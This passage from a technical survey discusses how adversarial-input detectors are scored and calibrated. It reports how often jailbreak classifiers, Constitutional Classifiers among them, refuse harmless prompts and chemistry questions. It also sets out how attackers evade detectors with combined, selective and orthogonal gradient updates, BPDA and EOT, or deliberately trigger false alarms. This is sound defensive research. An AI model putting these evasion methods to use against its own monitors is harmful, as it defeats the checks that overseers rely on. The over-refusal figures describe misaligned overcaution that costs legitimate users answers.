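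The MNIST results also show that a user who needs a label every time would be far better off without CPR, though one who can accept refusals would choose it. At the usual budget of 0.3, the TRADES classifier with CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 95.8%. When rejecting an altered image counted as an error whatever the size of the alteration, its accuracy was at most 0.4%, because an attacker could get almost any image rejected by using the full budget. The same classifier without rejection labelled 89.3% of the images correctly under attack.

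### Accuracy on the inputs that get through

Another approach fixes how many natural images the system may reject and then measures accuracy on the attacked images that it accepts. Addepalli and colleagues evaluate feature level stochastic smoothing (FLSS) this way. FLSS is an adversarially trained classifier that makes 100 slightly randomised predictions for each input. It outputs the most common label and rejects the input if too few predictions agree on that label.

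They set the threshold so that at most 10% of the natural test images are both correctly labelled and rejected. They then run several attacks on every image and count two groups. $FC$ is the share of images that the system accepts and labels correctly under every attack. $FW$ is the share for which at least one attack gets a wrong label accepted. The accuracy on accepted images is

$$\frac{FC}{FC+FW}.$$

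On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $FC/(FC+FW)$ was 56.2% for FLSS and 53.0% for the strongest of the adversarially trained baselines, which rejected low-confidence inputs. FLSS labelled slightly fewer images correctly under attack, with an $FC$ of 43.2% against 44.1%. Its ratio was higher because it rejected more of the images it would have misclassified, which kept $FW$ at 33.7%, against 39.1% for the baseline.

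That may be a worthwhile improvement, but the ratio alone cannot show it. Images that an attacker can get rejected but not mislabelled are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so a system that accepted only one attacked image and labelled it correctly would score 100%. The 10% limit does not prevent this because it applies only to rejections of natural images. Addepalli and colleagues therefore also report the largest share of images that attacks can get rejected, which was 47.4% for FLSS.

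Their results for CCAT show how much two reasonable measures can differ. The attacks could get every image rejected, so $FC$ and the accuracy on accepted images were both 0, but $FW$ was only 8.5%. CCAT labelled 89.9% of natural images correctly before rejection, and the threshold could remove at most 10 percentage points of those. Subtracting those 10 points and $FW$ gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 71% against the same attacks. Chen and colleagues later used an attack designed for confidence thresholds, with the same budget, and measured 27.7% for their own CCAT model.

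Stutz, Hein and Schiele evaluated CCAT with a confidence-thresholded robust error, which also considers only inputs whose confidence is above the threshold. They allowed it to reject at most 1% of correctly labelled natural images, a much stricter limit than the 10% for FLSS. Even equal percentages may not be comparable, because papers calculate them from different sets of images. Addepalli and colleagues' 10% is a share of all natural test images, while Chen and colleagues' 5% is a share of those that the classifier labels correctly. If a classifier labels 80% of the test set correctly, rejecting correctly labelled images that make up 10% of the whole set means rejecting 12.5% of the correctly labelled ones.

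### A fixed price for each rejection

The oldest way to score rejections comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. A correct label gets a penalty of 0, a wrong label gets a penalty of 1, and a rejection gets a fixed penalty $c$ between 0 and 1. If the most likely label has probability $p$ of being correct, giving that label has an expected penalty of $1-p$. The system should therefore reject the input when $p < 1-c$. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.3, the system should give a label only when $p$ is at least 0.7.

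This rule is a poor detector because it needs trustworthy probabilities, and an adversarial input can make a classifier almost certain of a wrong label. The rule's loss is still useful for scoring, and it sets an explicit penalty for a refusal. It is a special case of the total robust loss, with $\ell(r)=c$ at every distance.

In the worked example, suppose the attacker cannot get a wrong label accepted for the 4 natural images that the detector flags even without an attack. A robust classifier that never rejects is right on 87 natural images and 50 attacked ones. With $c=0.3$, the losses per 100 inputs for the system, the robust classifier, and a system that rejects everything are as follows.

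| Cost per 100 inputs, $c=0.3$ | All natural | All attacked |
|---|---|---|
| System in the example | 5.2 | 43.2 |
| Robust classifier, no rejection | 13 | 50 |
| Rejecting everything | 30 | 30 |

The system with the detector has by far the lowest loss on natural inputs and a lower loss than the robust classifier in both columns. But if every input is attacked, switching the system off would give a lower loss. The best option overall depends on how many inputs are attacked, and the accuracy figures don't include that information.

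A fixed penalty for rejection is the same for an untouched photograph as for one that an attacker has altered heavily, although many users would welcome the second rejection. Chen's stratified losses can penalize the two differently, but the user has to choose a whole function instead of one number.

### What a paper should report

Most of these measures can be computed from three facts about each test image: what the system does with the unaltered image, whether any attack gets a wrong label accepted, and the smallest alteration found that gets the image rejected. The last two need separate attacks on the complete system, because an attacker who wants a wrong label accepted has to avoid being flagged. A paper that published these facts would let readers choose their own scoring convention.

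The main number reported should be robust accuracy with detection, as Tramèr urges, because it covers both natural and altered inputs and allows a direct comparison with classifiers that have no detector. An evaluation should also report the accuracy with flags counted as errors. A large gap between the two means that the system relies on rejecting inputs, and the robustness curve then shows how small a change is enough to cause a rejection.

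The results should list the threshold on its own line, with the false-positive rate, the data used to set the threshold, and the accuracy on natural inputs when false alarms count as errors. They should also include the ROC curve and the rejection rate under harmless noise, which few papers report.

A paper should also report the attack budget, the distance measure and the undefended classifier's accuracy under the same attack. The budget can determine whether a result is believable. Raghuram's detector reportedly missed at most 5% of adversarial MNIST images at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. Tramèr points out that this budget is well above the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can usually replace the image with a real image of a different digit, which no detector could recognise as altered.

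## The cost of flagging natural inputs

Every useful detector flags some natural inputs, and the people who sent them don't get the labels they should have. The defender roughly controls how often this happens by setting the threshold, but the actual rate also depends on the number of validation inputs and on whether later inputs resemble them.

### Setting a threshold from natural data

To set a threshold, the defender scores a validation set $V$ of natural inputs that the model has not trained on and chooses the share $\alpha$ of them that the detector may flag. The threshold is the matching quantile of the scores:

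$$\tau = \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\{s(x) : x \in V\}.$$

With 5,000 validation images and a permitted false positive rate of $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the detector may flag five of them, so the threshold $\tau$ is the sixth-highest score. Meng wants the threshold as low as the permitted rate allows, because a lower threshold lets the detector catch smaller perturbations.

The ranking argument behind PixelDefend's p-values also gives the expected rate of flagging new natural inputs. If a new natural input comes from the same source as the validation set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the validation scores. Its chance of scoring above the $k$-th highest of $n$ validation scores is therefore $k/(n+1)$. In the example this is 6/5,001, or 0.12%, slightly above the defender's 0.1% target. The lowest nonzero rate that can be set this way with $n$ inputs is $1/(n+1)$, so a defender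 with 200 validation inputs cannot calibrate a detector to 0.1%.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's internal activations using only 64 of 32,768 features at a time. The defender then compares 800 natural images with 100 altered ones and picks the 256 features whose activity rises most on the altered images. The score is the average number of these features active per part of the image. The paper also tests the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score, but this error hardly differed between natural and adversarial images.

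SAEgis needs altered images to choose its features, but it sets its threshold using only natural images, with a validation set of 100 and a target of flagging 2%. If the threshold is the third-highest score, so that two of those images exceed it, a new image from the same source has a 3/101 chance, about 3%, of being flagged. This 3% is an average over all the validation sets the defender might have drawn. For a single set of 100, the true rate will be between 0.8% and 6.2% about nine times out of ten. A larger validation set would narrow that range, and natural images are easy to collect.

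### When the incoming data change

The calculation above fails if new inputs come from a different source. The SAEgis experiments tested this by setting the threshold on one dataset and using the detector on another. Two of the datasets, NIPS17 and LLaVA, contain ordinary pictures, and the third contains medical images. The published precision and recall determine how many of the 100 natural test images each detector flagged. The table gives the results for tests that used FOA-Attack, a recent attack, to alter images. The baseline compares the model's internal vectors with the average vectors of natural and altered images. Both SAEgis and the baseline combine three layers of the model.

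| Threshold set on | Tested on | Baseline, FPR | SAEgis, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 2% | 1% |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 7% | 2% |
| Medical | Medical | 1% | 5% |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 4% | 1% |
| LLaVA | Medical | 43% | 2% |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 78% | 22% |
| Medical | LLaVA | 96% | 16% |

In the first three rows, where the source did not change, the rates differ from 2% by about as much as expected from such small samples. In the last two rows, the baseline flags most ordinary pictures. SAEgis flags far fewer, but 22% is still eleven times its target.

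It is hard to predict whether a threshold will turn out too low or too high. A single-layer version of SAEgis, with its threshold set on LLaVA, flagged 41 of the 100 natural medical images when its features were chosen using altered images from an older attack. When the features were chosen using a newer attack, it flagged one natural image but missed 34% of the adversarial images, because the scores of the medical images had shifted downwards and the threshold was now too high.

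Recalibrating on natural data from the new source restores the FPR, but it can't restore detection if the natural and adversarial scores overlap there. A third method in the same experiments, which uses the model's attention patterns, may show this effect. It flagged exactly two natural images in every test, including those where the dataset changed. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so its threshold may have been set on the test images themselves. If so, that is the only reason its FPR stayed at 2%. Even with the FPR at 2%, the share of FOA-Attack images it caught fell from 92% on medical images to 28% after the move to LLaVA.

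A defender can notice a change in the source of the data without knowing which inputs are adversarial. If a detector set to flag 2% of natural inputs starts flagging 20% of its inputs, either the data have changed or someone is attacking on a large scale, and checking a few dozen flagged inputs will usually show which. A shift that lowers the scores is harder to spot because the only sign is fewer flags.

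### How much accuracy MagNet lost

On MNIST, Meng allowed each of MagNet's two detectors to flag 0.1% of the 5,000 validation images. With MagNet in place, accuracy on the 1,000 natural test images fell from 99.4% to 99.1%, a loss of three images. Meng calls this drop negligible.

Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, from 90.6% to 86.8%. Meng allowed the reconstruction detector to flag 0.5% of validation images and each of the two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs to flag 1%. The share of images that did not get a correct label rose by two fifths, from 9.4% to 13.2%, though Meng describes this reduction in accuracy as small too.

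False alarms within the permitted rates can't explain all of this. Even if no two detectors flagged the same image, together they would flag 2.5% of natural images, which leaves at least 1.3 points unexplained. The false alarm rates may have been slightly higher on the test set than on the validation set, but with 5,000 validation images the difference should be small.

The rest probably comes from the reformer, the autoencoder that replaces every accepted image with its reconstruction. A separate experiment supports this. For the defence that picks an autoencoder at random, Meng measured the classifier's accuracy on natural images reconstructed by each of eight autoencoders, apparently without detectors. Accuracy was between 88.7% and 89.3%, a loss of 1.3 to 1.9 points. Those autoencoders had a different design from the one in the main test, so the figures are only a guide.

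The reformer's share may well be larger than 1.3 points. Flagging an image lowers accuracy only if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. The two detectors that compare outputs tend to flag images on which the classifier is unsure, and it gets many of those wrong. If the classifier would have mislabelled a third of the flagged images, flagging the full 2.5% would lower accuracy by only 1.7 points, and the reformer would account for 2.1.

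Tuning the system by raising the thresholds would recover only the accuracy lost to flags. The reformer's errors would remain, and they are worse for the user in one respect, because an image that the reformer has spoiled gets a wrong label without the warning that a flag provides.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

MagNet's permitted rates are low for the research literature. Many papers report results at an FPR of 5%, including those by Qin, Li and Bryniarski, and Raghuram allowed rates of up to 20%. One reason for using higher rates is that a test set of 10,000 images contains only ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%, too few for a precise measurement. However, these higher rates can make a detector useless in a service where attacks are rare.

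Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of them with an FPR of 1%. It flags 95 adversarial inputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 natural inputs, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 flagged inputs, fewer than 1% are attacks. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are adversarial, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{\pi(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

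With the same million inputs and the same detection rate, other false-positive rates give the following results.

| FPR | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,980 | 0.05% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Catching more attacks barely reduces the share of flags that are false alarms. If a detector caught all 100 attacks at an FPR of 1%, 99% of its flags would still be false alarms. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer systems for break-ins. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise an attack.

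The table holds detection at 95% throughout, which is optimistic. In practice, a lower FPR requires a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. If reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.1% cut detection from 95% to 50%, about 5% of flags would be attacks, five times the previous share, but half of the attacks would get through.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is higher on a test set with equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs than it would be where attacks are rare. In one test on LLaVA images, SAEgis caught 99 of 100 adversarial images and flagged two of 100 natural ones, which gave it a precision of 98%. With the same error rates and one attack in 10,000 inputs, its precision would be 0.5%.

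Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an input is flagged. At an FPR of 1%, the service in the example refuses about 105 natural inputs for every attack it stops. That may be acceptable if a successful attack does great harm and a refusal only sends the user to a passcode screen. If people review each flag for a minute, they spend 168 hours on the million inputs to find 95 attacks. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real attack are also likely to start approving flagged inputs without checking them carefully.

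A detector that needs little computation can make a review practical if it is used only to choose inputs for a better detector. The first detector's false alarms then take up computing time instead of causing refusals. If it passes on 5% of inputs and misses few attacks, attacks are nearly twenty times as common among the inputs that the second detector receives. This works only to the extent that the two detectors make different mistakes. If the second flags the same grainy photographs as the first, it would confirm those false alarms.

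### Who gets flagged

An FPR is an average, and some kinds of natural input are flagged more often than others. Reconstruction and likelihood scores are high for inputs that the model of natural data reconstructs or predicts poorly. Among photographs, those are cluttered scenes, noisy pictures from cheap cameras or dim rooms, and subjects that were rare in the training set. Addepalli's test with random changes of one grey level showed that CCAT, which uses the classifier's confidence instead, was even more sensitive to noise. Blurred pictures can also trigger the detectors that compare the classifier's outputs.

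The same users are likely to be flagged repeatedly. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who uploads 200 photographs will get two flags on average. If false alarms were independent, about 87% of such users would get at least one. In practice, a user with a good camera may get none, while a user whose camera has a dirty sensor may have most of an album rejected.

Text detectors also flag harmless inputs. A perplexity filter, for example, flags text to which its language model assigns low probability, which can include part numbers, unusual names and passages in languages that were rare in the model's training data. Other detectors react to a prompt's apparent topic. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give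 answers it would otherwise refuse. They aimed for an FPR of 5% on ordinary prompts and then tested the detectors on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" or a shopkeeper's question about which methods of shoplifting to look out for.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, alarming but harmless prompts | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
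| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 38% |
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 71% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 95% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 73% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | 95% |

SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the prompt, caught the most jailbreaks but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Three of the eight detectors, however, flagged fewer alarming prompts than ordinary ones. One of these, SmoothLLM, makes small random changes to a prompt and checks whether the model's response stays the same.

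MTK, the detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose, performed best and also comes closest to modelling natural data. At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks a set of reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks. However, a quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts looked alarming, which gave it an advantage on this test.

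Training the other detectors on similar examples helped some of them. SelfDefend's false positive rate on alarming but harmless prompts fell from 55% to 26%, and it still caught 99% of jailbreaks. SaP's rate fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of jailbreaks it caught dropped from 73% to 41%. Extra training data therefore can't always separate alarming but harmless prompts from jailbreaks, because some detectors rely on features that both share.

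A detector can have a low overall FPR but a high FPR for a small group. If 1% of a service's natural prompts contained alarming words and the detector flagged 55% of those, they would add only about half a percentage point to the overall FPR. These false positives would affect people such as nurses asking about overdoses, novelists and security staff, who have good reasons to write such prompts every day.

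### Refusal rates in production

Anthropic has published how often its jailbreak detectors block real traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, fine-tuned language models to recognise requests and answers that could help someone build weapons capable of mass casualties. They trained the models on synthetic examples, generated using a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. These detectors involve the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as reconstruction and likelihood scores, although they do not model natural data.

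The first version withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployed. An improved version refused about 1.74%. It blocked more of a sample of the testers' prompts than the first version did, but the testers had not designed those prompts to attack it.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. To set its thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers, one reading the user's input and one the model's output. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three separate limits on false alarms:

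- an increase of at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations;
- an FPR of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse.

Because false alarms are uneven, it is sensible to set separate limits for different kinds of prompt. A single limit on ordinary traffic would allow almost any rate on a rare kind. Even with separate limits, the false alarms mostly affected chemists. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the unguarded model already refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The FPR was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that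 larger classifiers generally had lower rates on both sets at the same robustness, so part of the problem is that small models can't separate advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% of queries. They measured it over a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the detector ran without acting on its decisions. At that rate, a user who sends 20 queries a day would be refused about once every 100 days if refusals were spread evenly.

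The system uses the two-step arrangement described above. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final decision depends on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. The probe adds almost no computation because the language model has already computed the activations. A flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the probe can flag far more exchanges than the system refuses.

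The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of an answer, because the detector checks the answer as the model writes it and a single flag stops the rest. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 0.01% chance of a false flag, 9.5% of answers would be cut off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and they apply a running average in use, so one odd token is not enough to stop an answer.

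Cunningham et al. compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma et al., but most of that drop did not come from the new design. When they rebuilt the older design, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. They had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit than the earlier ones. The two studies also differ in the models, the forbidden topics and apparently the unit of measurement, since Sharma's rate is a share of conversations and Cunningham's is a share of queries. This difference matters because a conversation with several queries has several chances to be refused.

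A change of data can also lower the refusal rate. A third system, which applies a single classifier to the input and output together, was calibrated on WildChat to the same 0.1% target but refused 0.038% of production traffic. Production traffic evidently contained a smaller share of suspicious-looking exchanges than WildChat did.

The 0.05% counts every refusal, including correct ones, so the false alarm rate is lower. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get forbidden information and the system caught them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct. The figure is again an average. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the people who were refused most often under the old system may not have gained as much as everyone else.

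### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker can also make the detector flag inputs that the system ought to label. This takes an ordinary gradient attack in which each step changes the input to raise the detector's score $s(x)$, rather than the classifier's loss, until the score passes $\tau$. This is easier than getting a wrong label accepted, because the attacker has to influence only one model and doesn't need to keep the score low.

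An attacker can raise a reconstruction score by exaggerating whatever the autoencoder already fails to copy. Suppose the threshold is 7, the cluttered street scene from earlier has an $L_2$ error of 6, and the autoencoder's output doesn't change when the input is perturbed. A perturbation of size 1 in the direction of $x - ae(x)$ then brings the error up to the threshold, and anything larger gets the image flagged. A perturbation at right angles to the existing error would need a size of about 3.6 to reach the threshold. The picture of a plane against the sky, with an error of 2, needs a perturbation of size 5 even in the best direction. The natural inputs most prone to accidental false alarms are therefore also the easiest for an attacker to get flagged.

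Random noise raises both reconstruction and likelihood scores, so an attacker who puts a speckled film over a camera lens may get every picture flagged without using gradients or knowing anything about the detector. In Chen's results for CCAT, an attacker who knew the system got almost every MNIST image rejected with tiny changes. Stratified rejection losses penalise this weakness.

To harm somebody else, the attacker has to control part of an input that another person needs labelled, such as a road sign, shared document or web page. An assistant that screens everything it reads might refuse to summarise a long report because someone has added a paragraph of alarming words or scrambled text. Sharma's input classifier has instructions to flag any completely unintelligible conversation and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the content. These rules are a reasonable precaution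 against hidden requests, but they also give an outsider a simple way to trigger a refusal.

An attacker who controls only their own inputs can still overload the people who review flags. In the earlier example, reviewers faced about 10,000 flags per million inputs. Sending another 100,000 inputs that are sure to be flagged would take the attacker little effort and would hide the real attacks among them. The operator may respond by raising the threshold or switching the detector off, which may be what the attacker wanted. Limiting how many flagged inputs each account can submit for review reduces the problem, but an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

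If a defender resets the threshold using recent traffic to keep up with changes in the data, an attacker can also raise it by planting inputs with high scores. With a target false-alarm rate of 2% and 100 validation images, two planted images with very high scores account for all the flags allowed. The threshold then rises to the highest score of any natural image in the set, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The natural data for calibration should therefore come from a source that outsiders can't write to, even if that makes it a little out of date.

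## How an attacker targets the classifier and the detector together

An attack on a system with a detector has to meet two conditions at once. The classifier must give the altered input $x'$ a wrong label, and the detector's score for $x'$ must not exceed the threshold:

$$C(x') \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x') \le \tau.$$

The input must also stay within the perturbation budget. A static attack pursues only the first condition and leaves the second to luck. The standard adaptive attack puts both into one objective. If the attacker wants the label $t$, the attack minimises

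$$L(x',t) + \lambda\, s(x'),$$

where $L(x',t)$ is the classifier's loss for the target label and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the detector's score. PGD can minimise this sum by stepping against its gradient. An untargeted attack maximises $L(x',y) - \lambda\, s(x')$, which pushes the classifier away from the correct label.

### Why a score can be lowered like any other loss

Defenders train autoencoders and likelihood models by gradient descent, so these models are differentiable, and the attacker can use the same software to compute how the score changes with each pixel. For the squared reconstruction error, the gradient is

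$$\nabla_x \|x - ae(x)\|_2^2 = 2\,(I - J)^\top \big(x - ae(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the autoencoder's derivatives and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a likelihood score $-\log p(x)$, the gradient is $-\nabla_x \log p(x)$. The expected perturbation score treats a large gradient of this kind as evidence of tampering. An attacker can use it as directions for making the input look more natural.

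In a simple example, images have two pixels, whose values are always equal in natural images. An autoencoder that replaces both pixels with their average has an $L_2$ error of $|x_1 - x_2|/\sqrt{2}$, so natural images score 0. A linear classifier changes its label when $3x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. The natural image (0.4, 0.4) gives 1.6. The shortest way to the boundary is to add (0.12, 0.04), a change of $L_2$ size 0.126 that leaves a reconstruction error of 0.057. Adding (0.1, 0.1) also reaches the boundary but leaves no reconstruction error, so the attacker can avoid the detector with a change of size 0.141, which is 12% larger than the shortest one.

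The attack works because the classifier can be fooled by moving an image along the line of natural images as well as by moving it off that line. If the classifier could only be fooled by making the pixels unequal, the detector would be much harder to evade.

An attacker can differentiate Defense-GAN's score without differentiating through its search for the best vector $z^*$. At an exact minimum, a tiny change in $z^*$ has no first-order effect on the distance, so the attacker can hold $z^*$ fixed and use the gradient $2(x - G(z^*))$. In practice, this gradient is approximate because the search starts from random vectors and stops early.

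### How a weak adaptive attack misleads the defender

High accuracy under an adaptive attack can mean either that the system is robust or that the attack is poor. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original evaluations included adaptive attacks, but stronger ones substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

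The choice of loss can decide the outcome. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied runs the classifier repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units, and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. They merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", whose logit was

$$\big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i,$$

where $U(x)$ is the variation in the outputs. If the largest ordinary logit is 12 and $U(x)$ exceeds $\tau$ by 0.5, the extra class gets 18 and wins. If $U(x)$ is 0.5 below $\tau$, the extra class gets 6 and loses. Any input that this function assigns to the target label therefore meets both conditions.

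The construction had worked against detectors that output a logit, but this detector still caught 60% of the attacks, which a defender could have published as a fairly good result. The attack fell short because $U(x)$ depends on the classifier's probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no constant $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner objective balanced its terms. Attacks using a different loss defeated this detector as well.

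### Perturbation waste

The weighted sum has another weakness, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. An attack wastes its perturbation when it satisfies one condition by a wide margin but fails the other. For example, the detector may score an image as extremely natural while the classifier still labels it correctly.

Suppose the threshold is 7 and an attacker can choose among three altered versions of an image. The logit gap is the largest non-target logit minus the target logit, so the classifier outputs the target label when the gap is negative.

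| Version | Logit gap | Detector score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 7.5 | Wrong label, but flagged |
| B | −1 | 6.5 | Successful attack |
| C | 2 | 4 | Accepted, but correctly labelled |

Suppose the attack minimises the gap plus $\lambda$ times the score. With $\lambda = 1$, the sums for A, B and C are −2.5, 5.5 and 6, so the attack chooses A. With $\lambda = 4$, they are 20, 25 and 18, so it chooses C. The choice switches from A to C when $\lambda$ is about 3.4, and no value of $\lambda$ gives B the lowest sum. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss like this inconsistent, because even an optimiser that always found the minimum could fail to produce a successful attack.

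One remedy is to stop rewarding progress on a condition once the input satisfies it. If the two terms are replaced with $\max(\text{gap}, 0)$ and $\lambda\max(s - 7, 0)$, the loss is $0.5\lambda$ for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so B has the lowest loss for every positive $\lambda$.

Carlini and Wagner used a term of this kind against kernel density estimation, a likelihood score that compares an input's internal features with those of training images that have the same label. Their detector term reached zero once the altered image was more probable than half of the training images. They also split the attack into two phases so that each could have its own constant. The first phase fooled the classifier, and the second started from the resulting image and lowered the detector's score.

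The attacker must still choose $\lambda$ while the input fails both conditions. If one gradient is much longer than the other, it dominates each step. Bryniarski and colleagues also point out that a value of $\lambda$ that suits the end of the attack may not suit its beginning, and that in the worst case no single value works throughout.

### Selective and orthogonal updates

Selective updates remove $\lambda$ altogether. At each step, the attack checks the current label and follows only one gradient:

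$$\text{gradient used} = \begin{cases} \nabla L(x',t) & \text{if } C(x') \ne t,\\ \nabla s(x') & \text{if } C(x') = t.\end{cases}$$

The attack targets the classifier until it outputs $t$, then lowers the detector's score. If lowering the score brings back the correct label, the next step targets the classifier again. The rule as written would keep lowering the score even after both conditions hold, but the attacker can stop there.

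The attack can also stall because the gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the last. Orthogonal updates are meant to prevent this by removing from each step the part that would change the other objective.

Take $\nabla L = (3, 1)$ and $\nabla s = (-1, 1)$. An ordinary step against $\nabla L$ with step size 0.1 moves the input by (−0.3, −0.1). To first order, this lowers the classifier's loss by 1.0 but raises the detector's score by 0.2. The part of $\nabla L$ that lies along $\nabla s$ is

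$$\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|^2}\,\nabla s = \frac{-2}{2}\,(-1, 1) = (1, -1).$$

Subtracting it leaves (2, 2), which is at right angles to $\nabla s$. A step against (2, 2) with the same step size lowers the loss by 0.8 and leaves the score unchanged. The attacker accepts a one-fifth smaller reduction in the loss to avoid worsening the score.

The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite match this description. It subtracts $\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L}\nabla s$, which in the usual notation is the part of $\nabla s$ that lies along $\nabla L$. In the example that part is (−0.6, −0.2), and subtracting it from $\nabla L$ gives (3.6, 1.2), the original gradient made 20% longer. The step would therefore raise the detector's score by 0.24, more than the ordinary step did. The text beside the formula describes the result as orthogonal to the detector's gradient, which requires $\nabla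 L - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla s}\nabla L$. The printed formula is correct only if the subscript denotes the vector being projected, the reverse of the usual convention.

The geometry holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the input moves. Taking the sign of each coordinate, as PGD does for $L_\infty$ budgets, can also mean the step is no longer perpendicular to the other gradient. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, removing the shared part would leave no direction to step in, though this is unlikely with thousands of pixels. In tests by Bryniarski and colleagues, selective updates worked better against some detectors and orthogonal updates against others. They warn against applying either one blindly to a new defence.

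### When gradients are missing or random

Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few levels. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real step when computing the output but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding or noise removal, the replacement can be the identity function, because the step's output is close to its input.

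An attacker can also replace part of a detector with a trained model. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a detector that counts how often certain differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, then passes the counts to an ensemble that is hard to differentiate. They replaced the counting with a smooth approximation and the ensemble with a small neural network trained on the counts, and used that network's gradients.

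Sometimes the attacker can avoid a step that has no useful gradient. PixelDefend's p-value changes in jumps because it is a rank based on the log-probability, $\log p(x)$. Raising $\log p(x)$ can't lower the p-value, so the attacker can optimise $\log p(x)$ directly.

If the defence makes random choices $r$, the gradient differs from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it over $n$ runs:

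$$\frac{\nabla_x h(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x h(x, r_n)}{n}.$$

Here $h(x, r)$ is the attacker's loss when the defence makes the choices $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are its choices in the separate runs. Averaging over 100 independent runs reduces the random error to a tenth of that in a single run. MagNet chooses at random among only eight autoencoders, so an attacker can compute the average over all eight exactly. Meng's experiment didn't include this attack. An input that does well on average can still fail on some draws, so the evaluation should test the finished input repeatedly, with the defence making new random choices each time.

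If no approximation gives a useful direction, the attacker can use methods that need only the system's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that these methods sometimes work better than gradient attacks even when the attacker knows all the parameters.

### When parameters are hidden

An attacker who knows the type of defence but not its parameters can train a local copy, attack that copy, and rely on the altered inputs transferring to the original. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by splitting the MNIST training set in half and training a classifier on each half, with an extra class for adversarial inputs. They gave the attacker full access to the first classifier and tested the altered images on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

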